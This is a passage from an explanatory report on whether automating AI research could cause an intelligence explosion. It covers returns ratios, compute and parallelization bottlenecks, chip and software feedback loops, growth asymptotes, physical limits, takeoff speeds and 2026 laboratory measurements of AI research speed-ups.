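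The dispute therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to discover and test. That is some reason for pessimism, but AIs doing research might become better than people at predicting large experiments from small ones, which would ease the bottleneck.

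Software can also improve a great deal before a bottleneck takes effect. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a standard formula in which σ is about 0.83. With an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers but no additional chips, software would improve about 30 times as fast as it does today. If thinking and experiments have equal weight and σ is 0.5, the same formula gives at most a twofold speed-up. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ are −0.10 and 2.58, so the data can't distinguish between these cases.

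### How many researchers can work at once?

More researchers also need useful work to do. According to Chan's paper, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Under the simple equation with λ at 0.7, a thousandfold increase in researchers overnight would make progress 126 times as fast the same day, and a millionfold increase would make it about 16,000 times as fast.

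That is hard to believe. The equation accounts for some duplicated work by letting λ be below 1, but it puts no limit on how far researchers can split up a project. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds such a limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a team of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they cannot double the factory's output within ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements one after another. A good simulator of the factory would let them test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools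 parallelization technology, and in his model the scarcer of researchers and this technology limits progress.

Several outcomes are possible once AI does the research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual result holds, and r decides the outcome.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology that the researchers are working on, an explosion happens more slowly.
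- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

Under this model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Historical data can't settle the question, even with a perfect measurement of r, because human research teams never grew fast enough to reveal the limit.

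AI systems have advantages over human researchers. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and copies can exchange code and results without years of training. Trammell thinks that replacing people with AI could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. He also points out that copies of one of today's models tend to think alike, which is a disadvantage. A hundred Einsteins, for example, might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together.

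Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he considers forecasts of its timing incomplete. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each team achieves in a fixed period. This would show the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit moves.

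### Software, chip design and chip production

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of chips. But AI could also help design and manufacture chips, so an intelligence explosion could still happen even if the software feedback loop is weak. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes separate feedback loops for software, chip design and chip manufacturing. Its estimates of whether each loop could accelerate by itself leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

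| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | r | Chance of acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | AI research | training a new model: about 3 months | about 1, perhaps slightly more | 50% |
| Chip design | research at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | fitting new technology into factories and making the chips: many months | about 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | building and running chip factories, with the help of robots | building the factories: years | above 1 | 80% |

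The software loop will probably start first, because AI companies already have the data and can test most of their work on a computer. Chip design needs more physical experiments, and specialists pass on much of the knowledge in person. Chip production is likely to come last because it needs capable robots. The software loop has the shortest delays, but also the weakest evidence of acceleration.

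The high value for chip design comes from the record of Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through 21 or 22 doublings while research effort doubled only a little over four times, which gives an r of about 5. Forethought adjusts this figure several times, for instance because research also needs equipment and because better chips let companies train more capable AI, and ends up at about 4. It is still only 65% confident, partly because experts think current chip technology is approaching its physical limits, in which case past returns may not last.

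For chip production, the argument depends more on logic than on data. If robots can build everything a robot factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. That gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce materials would lower it, although better technology has so far more than made up for such shortages. The argument is convincing once robots can do all of this work, including mining and transport, but they are still far from that.

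### How the loops combine

A loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself may do so in combination with another. Suppose that software and chip design both have λ at 0.6 and β at 1, so r is 0.6 for each. Better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers, who then work on both. If growth were steady, it would have to satisfy:

- software growth = 0.6 × (software growth + chip growth)
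- chip growth = 0.6 × (software growth + chip growth)

Adding the two lines gives total growth = 1.2 × total growth, which no positive growth rate can satisfy. Research effort keeps rising faster than the difficulty, so growth accelerates. In this simple case, the combined r is the sum of the returns ratios, 1.2. Forethought uses the same rule to estimate a chance of acceleration of about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% for all three loops.

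*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of many sectors. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive, and higher economic output can pay for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

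To test this, one can write a matrix of how strongly each technology's level affects the speed of progress in every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the whole network reinforces itself, is above 1. With only one technology, this eigenvalue is 1 + λ − β, which Ord calls r. In the software and chips example, it is 1.2.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assumed AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The model reached a vertical asymptote within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over more tasks quickly enough.

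The simulation shows that when software research is fully automated, a small amount of automation elsewhere can matter a great deal. But it assumes full automation of software research without predicting when that will happen, so it gives a length of time rather than a calendar date. The economic loop also depends on spending decisions, because higher output pays for more research only if its owners choose to spend it that way. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still get most of their funding from investors, who can change their minds, rather than from revenue.

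## How fast could an intelligence explosion go, and what would stop it?

If AI did all the research on faster computers, each improvement would help it make the next one sooner. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, worked out in 1985 that this could make computers infinitely fast in a finite time. Ord gives a simple version of his argument. Suppose that AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after that, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computers are infinitely fast.

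For this to happen, AI would have to do all the work, including the work in the factories. Each doubling would have to take no more research than the last, which has not been true of chips. New chips would also have to replace the old ones almost at once. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half. The twentieth would take two minutes, and no factory could make and install a new generation of chips that quickly.

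The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes money. He assumed that human researchers double the computing power a dollar buys every four years, and that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, human and artificial. The model has two steps:

- yearly growth of the research community = spending × computing power per dollar
- growth rate of computing power per dollar = constant × size of the research community

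If the first year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists, the formula reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. The date therefore depends on how much people choose to spend. Solomonoff did not expect infinite growth. He wrote that such results usually show that the equations have broken down, but he did expect at least hundredfold growth in the 11-year case.

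### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Most models of an intelligence explosion make the speed of progress proportional to some fixed power of AI capability, A. If the power is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and always has a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing that kind of equation. His counterexample, with a constant k added, is:

dA/dt = k × A × log A

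Here the growth rate is k × log A. It rises without limit, but it doubles only when A reaches the square of its earlier value. Suppose A starts at 10 and k is set so that log A doubles every year. A is then 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, but it is still finite, and it remains finite at every later date.

To test any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), one adds up the time that each small step takes:

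time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level upwards

If A grows at a rate f(A), the time it takes to grow without limit is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity. If that time is finite, the growth curve has a vertical asymptote. When f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the time is 1 unit. When f(A) = A × log A, the time is infinite, so there is no asymptote.

This second kind of growth could occur if each AI researcher learned a little from all the others, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Kurzweil suggested the same equation in 2003, partly because it avoids infinity. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) notes that he also derived hyperbolic growth in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* but dismissed it. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine "given apparently finite resources of matter".

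Ord thinks growth is unlikely to follow this particular equation, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily slow it down. His more general reason to expect acceleration without an asymptote is that each round of improvement takes time.

### The time one round takes

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in steps. They develop a model, train it and then use it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. The howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises about ten times a second.

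If the generation time is fixed, capability can't have a vertical asymptote, however large the steps are, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each three-month round adds the square of the current level. Capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million within 15 months. The continuous version of this equation reaches infinity after three months, but the version with rounds never does. The same holds if rounds get shorter but can't fall below some minimum length.

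An asymptote therefore requires two things:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability add up without limit.

The first condition requires more than rounds that shrink towards zero. Both cases in the table have such rounds, but only one has an asymptote.

| Rounds completed | Years passed, if round n takes 1/2^n years | Years passed, if round n takes 1/n years |
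| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.9 |
| 100 | just under 1 | 5.2 |
| 1 million | just under 1 | 14.4 |
| all | 1 | no limit |

In the right-hand column, the millionth round takes about half a minute, yet the total time still grows. In the middle column, infinitely many rounds fit into one year, so even a gain of one unit per round would reach infinity.

An asymptote is a poor guide to how dramatic an explosion would be, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. This curve has no asymptote, but if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This curve has an asymptote about a century away, yet A rises by only about 14 in the first 13 years. Over the next few years, the first curve would be far more worrying.

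A few measurements also can't show whether a growth curve has a vertical asymptote. If AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, growth is faster than exponential but capability never reaches infinity. The outcome depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of capability, so a returns ratio measured over a few years is only limited evidence. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

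### From human speed to machine speed

The generation time probably has a minimum. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools it works with. But Ord expects these gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves, and training a better model takes months. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore expects an explosion to pass through several phases:

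1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

For example, suppose every round doubles capability. The first round takes a year and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, so the formula reaches infinity after five years. If no round can take less than a month, capability after five years is about 65,000 times its starting level and doubles every month. At the original pace of one doubling a year, it would be 32 times its starting level.

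Ord's phases are only a plausible guess, because he assumes that each round brings roughly the same percentage gain. If the gains shrink, growth in the third phase could be closer to linear. If capability reaches its ceiling before the rounds reach their minimum length, the third phase may not happen.

### Infinite by which measure?

The shape of the curve also depends on how people measure capability. Suppose a system that fails once every 100 hours improves to once every 10,000 hours and then never fails again. Its mean time between failures, a common measure of reliability in engineering, becomes infinite, while its share of hours without a failure rises only from 99% to 99.99% and then to 100%. The same improvement therefore produces a vertical asymptote only on the first measure.

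METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would show that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be unable to learn from a few examples or have original ideas.

Ord compares this to a puzzle in physics. When Karl Schwarzschild described a black hole mathematically in 1916, his equations went to infinity at its edge. Physicists took decades to show that the infinity came from his choice of coordinates and that nothing becomes infinite there.

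Whether growth is "faster than exponential" depends on the scale, because exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. A vertical asymptote stays at the same date on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But the asymptote disappears if growth is converted to a measure that has a maximum, such as a percentage.

Most models of an intelligence explosion track software efficiency, which has the same problem. It could in principle go to infinity without producing a superintelligence. An AI with unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but it might still do badly at work where answers can't be checked automatically, because much recent training depends on such checks.

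### How much room is there?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far each kind of improvement could go. It measures progress in effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
| --- | --- |
| Software | about a trillionfold (10^12) |
| Chip technology, current type | about 200-fold |
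| Chip technology, near the limit for ordinary computing | about a millionfold (10^6) |
| Number of chips, with solar power on Earth | about 300,000-fold |
| Number of chips, with all the Sun's energy | about 10^14-fold |

Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Forethought estimates that this limit allows about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. Computers that avoid erasing information could go further, if anyone can build them.

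Energy limits the number of chips. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought made its estimate. That share could perhaps rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold.

The software figure is much less certain. Forethought estimates that a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and it guessed in early 2025 that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29. If both kinds of calculation are equally useful, software could become 100,000 times as efficient by matching the brain. Better teaching material and a better design than the brain's might add another factor of 10^4 to 10^10, for a total of 10^9 to 10^15, with 10^12 in the middle.

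An intelligence explosion may have less room left if it starts from models like Anthropic's in 2026. Most of these needed fewer than 10^26 calculations, according to Kaplan. The gap to the brain is then at most about a hundredfold, and the same method gives a total of roughly 10^6 to 10^12.

Even a trillionfold gain in software may be a smaller change than it sounds. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought calculates that the jumps in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 1,000 times as much effective computing power. At that rate, a trillionfold gain would equal four such jumps. Two jumps separate GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, from GPT-4, which could answer questions about law and science. Four more could well be enough for superintelligence, though the result would still be far from infinite intelligence.

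An explosion could also stop before it reached these limits. Neural networks may be a poor design compared with what is possible, or the first systems may have flaws they cannot overcome. Even the best possible reasoner would need experiments, could not predict chaotic systems far ahead, and would lose a sufficiently unfair game. Ord therefore warns against assuming that every explosion ends in a machine that knows everything.

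### Training runs, factories and data

Developers may have to train each new generation of AI from scratch, which would slow an intelligence explosion rather than put a ceiling on how far it can go. Davidson modelled this delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

| First training run | Effect of retraining | Length of the explosion |
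| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 days | takes about 3 times as long | more than 10 months |
| 30 days | takes about 2 times as long | more than 7 months |

The explosion was shorter than this only when he used very extreme assumptions. So retraining doesn't prevent an explosion in his model, but it makes one that lasts only days or weeks unlikely. Developers can avoid part of the delay by improving a finished model with further training or better tools, which takes much less time.

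Hardware takes longer to improve than software. Factories can start to make a new chip design within weeks, but Forethought estimates that it would take them about a year to produce as many chips as already exist. New chip factories take years to build. An explosion that depends on better chips or more of them would therefore probably start more gradually than one driven by software alone.

Power is another constraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before they reached limits on power and other resources, probably within a decade. Those limits are much closer than the ones set by physics. A power shortage would slow a software explosion less than one that needs more hardware, because a software explosion could continue on chips companies already have.

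AI also needs good training data. Developers use the best text on the internet, pay experts to demonstrate tasks and have AI rebuild software that people wrote. These methods all depend on what humans can already do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that AI above the human level would have to make better data than any that exists, and that this would slow progress. But it argues that progress would not stop, because trial and error can already produce better data than humans do.

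AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess after four hours of training against itself. A program can play enormous numbers of chess games and get a clear result from each one. It is much harder to build a similar practice environment for running a company or choosing a research project. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need fundamentally new methods before it can learn much more from each example. How much this limits AI progress therefore depends on how well skills learned from tasks with checkable results carry over to other work.

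### Fast, moderate or slow

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides takeoffs into three kinds. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A slow takeoff would leave time to pass laws and build new institutions, but a fast one might be over before most people noticed it. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was unlikely.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also considers a takeoff within days or weeks plausible. It compares AI with human experts, who rely on recognising patterns and simulating events in their minds, and finds no meaningful minimum for how long AI would need to surpass them. But the lack of a known minimum is weak evidence for a very fast takeoff. Training a leading model takes about three months, so a takeoff within days would have to come almost entirely from improvements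 that don't require training a new model.

In the older debate, Yudkowsky thought that one AI system might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected many to advance together. Christiano, who also expected gradual change, argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it. That earlier system would be valuable, so companies would use it widely, and it would speed up the economy before the better one arrived.

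In 2018, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff would still be very fast, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. Bostrom would call many of these takeoffs moderate.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Yudkowsky argued that a small improvement in AI might have enormous effects, because fairly small changes to ape brains produced a species that could travel to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution did not select for engineering ability, so it could easily miss large gains in it. He argued that AI companies are looking for such gains and would probably find the smaller ones first.

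Events so far fit the gradual view better. Companies sold useful AI for years before any system could do all of a researcher's work, and several now have systems that can do part of it. But Yudkowsky's main claim, about what happens once AI can improve itself without much human help, remains untested. Ord's analysis partly supports each side. When a loop is close to accelerating, a small improvement can completely change its long-term course, as Yudkowsky expected. But the change still takes many rounds, and each round takes time.

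Christiano's test might also miss a sudden explosion in software. AI could improve enormously within a year with little immediate effect on world output, because companies take time to adopt new technology and build new factories.

### How many years of progress could fit into one?

More recent forecasts compare an explosion with the normal pace of progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. Their answer depends on the initial speed-up, the returns ratio and the distance to the limits of software. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

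Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the leading models of spring 2026. If each round takes three months, the four rounds in a year would each have to bring two and a half years of progress to produce ten years' worth. That is demanding, although developers could also improve their models between training runs.

These percentages are judgements informed by a model, and one author conceded that they are much more uncertain about the limits of software than the range they used implies. He agreed that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. It should also make small ones more likely, if the starting models have already used up part of the room for improvement.

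Progress in AI could speed up without equally fast progress in other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of technological progress into that decade. It predicts that AI will provide far more effort than this, even after allowing for slow experiments. It also argues that average progress could be very fast if mathematics and computer science raced ahead while drug development lagged behind. In that case, much of daily life could stay the same despite the high average.

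Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes very rapid AI improvement as quite plausible once AI does all AI research. It expresses less confidence that huge numbers of expert AIs could then build radically new technologies within a couple of years, because a shortage of skilled workers may not be the main obstacle.

A tenfold acceleration would be hard to manage even without an asymptote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast, while people still think and talk at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

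## What do measurements from AI laboratories show so far?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed figures on how they use AI in their own research. The figures bear on three questions that are easy to confuse: how much of the work AI does, how much it speeds up research, and whether each speed-up leads to another. AI could do most of a laboratory's tasks without speeding it up much if the remaining tasks take most of the time. A laboratory could also double its pace once, when good coding tools arrived, and then stay at that pace for years, but an intelligence explosion requires repeated speed-ups.

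### How much of the work does AI do?

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, writing and running code, and an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked.

OpenAI's research workforce would have roughly quadrupled if an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's. But running time accumulates whether or not an agent solves the problem, and a researcher who sets four agents to work on one problem may use only one of the results.

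Spending rose even faster. In January the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as rising to about $150 by June, levelling off, and then climbing steeply from late July. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the jump may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

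OpenAI defines its automated "research intern" as handling only well-defined tasks under human direction. Agents still needed a lot of steering. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Each active experimenter at OpenAI ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. It expects the overall pace of research to rise less than the individual figures, because people will spend more and more of their time on the work that AI does worst.

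Anthropic tries to measure the share of research that AI does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at that level, compared with 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

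The Chinese news site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI did. If the grader consistently overestimates AI's share, the trend would still be roughly right, but the 26% could be well off.

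Even an exact share would not show how much faster research goes. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time and AI does that part instantly. The index would be the same whether the rest of the work takes as long as before, which makes research about 1.35 times as fast, or half as long, which makes it about 2.7 times as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

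### How much faster do people work?

The simplest way to measure how much AI helps a laboratory's staff is to ask them. Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams in March 2026, and their median estimate was a fourfold gain. To answer, they had to imagine doing the same projects without the Mythos Preview model or any other AI.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

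From August 2025 METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones.

| Developers | Period | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original group | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten from the original group | from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
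| 47 new developers | from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later results are unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. The experiment therefore missed many tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

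So the trial is poor evidence about the agents of late 2026, which are far better than the tools it tested, but it is much better evidence that self-reports need checking. METR (2026) similarly thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. When METR (2026) ran its own survey on gains in speed and value around March 2026, it warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

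Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, avoids self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in merged code. He assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, the gain in a researcher's total output is then:

gain = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result is well below eight because a researcher also has to think, read, plan experiments and talk to colleagues. Kwa then varied how easily more code can make up for less of this other work, and the result stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range. It changed so little because two effects nearly cancel out. If code were a poor substitute, extra code would help less, but researchers would also spend less time coding, so AI would have to speed up coding even more to produce eight times as much code.

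The share of time spent coding matters much more. With 30% instead of half, the formula gives 1.9, and with 70% it gives 4.3. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable.

A line of AI-written code may also be worth less than a line written by a person. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold and the gain in output to about twofold. Some of the code may be barely useful, such as an elaborate web page that nobody would have built by hand just to view a project.

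Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise, because AI probably already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. His best estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. That is lower than the staff's own estimate but still a large gain, and it would be larger if AI also helped with the rest of their work.

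### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research also needs chips for experiments, so doubling what each researcher gets done does not double the pace of progress. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. This is compatible with Kwa's estimate, but how closely the two agree depends on how much the supply of chips limits research.

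Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

overall speed-up = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With the same number of chips, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates this figure at about 5 and reports that a model from the AI Futures Project implies about 8. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which would be about 40.

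The table shows what each estimate implies if every doubling of researchers' speed raises the pace of progress by the same factor.

| Source | Researcher speed-up that doubles progress | Progress if researchers are 2.5 times as fast | Progress if they are 4 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
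| AI Futures Project | 8 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | about 40 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

Redwood Research is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure, and thinks researchers who worked 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace of progress. The intelligence explosion I. J. Good described would need a much larger speed-up than any in the table, but even at 1.5 times the old pace, three years of work would take two.

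These estimates describe the spring of 2026, and both companies have had stronger models since. When METR inspected Anthropic in October, its researchers saw evidence that outsiders can't. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain. Secrecy is therefore only one reason for the uncertainty.

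### Research with a score, and research without one

AI does best at research when it can measure whether each change has helped. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how slow the starting code is, so it would be a mistake to expect the same gain in real training.

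Agents have also done well on a problem in AI safety. In an Anthropic experiment, they looked for ways to let a weaker model train a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

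Most evaluations test this kind of work because it is easy to grade. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would any submission.

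They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But the agents lacked judgement about what to do when an idea failed.

One agent's paper was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. The agent tried and abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and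 narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

A weak setup doesn't seem to explain these problems. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and most of them appeared again. That agent did spend its money, but it used it all up in two days and left nearly 100 hours unused.

But two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the drafts, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team acknowledges that some of its members were already known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. The models tested are also no longer the strongest. The team could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 properly because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators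 wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, so the agents' present weaknesses may not last.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) is a larger test of this kind. It gives agents 15 open problems from science papers, along with the original paper, code and data. Another AI system then grades the answers, using success criteria that scientists wrote and a separate checklist for honest conduct. This is much cheaper than having experts spend days on each paper, but it works only if the AI grader can recognise good research.

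AI models seem to be weak at judging research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for a coin toss. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points and occasionally by ten, so the rerun doesn't show that models have become worse judges. But it gives no sign that they are getting better, even though the same models had improved greatly at other things.

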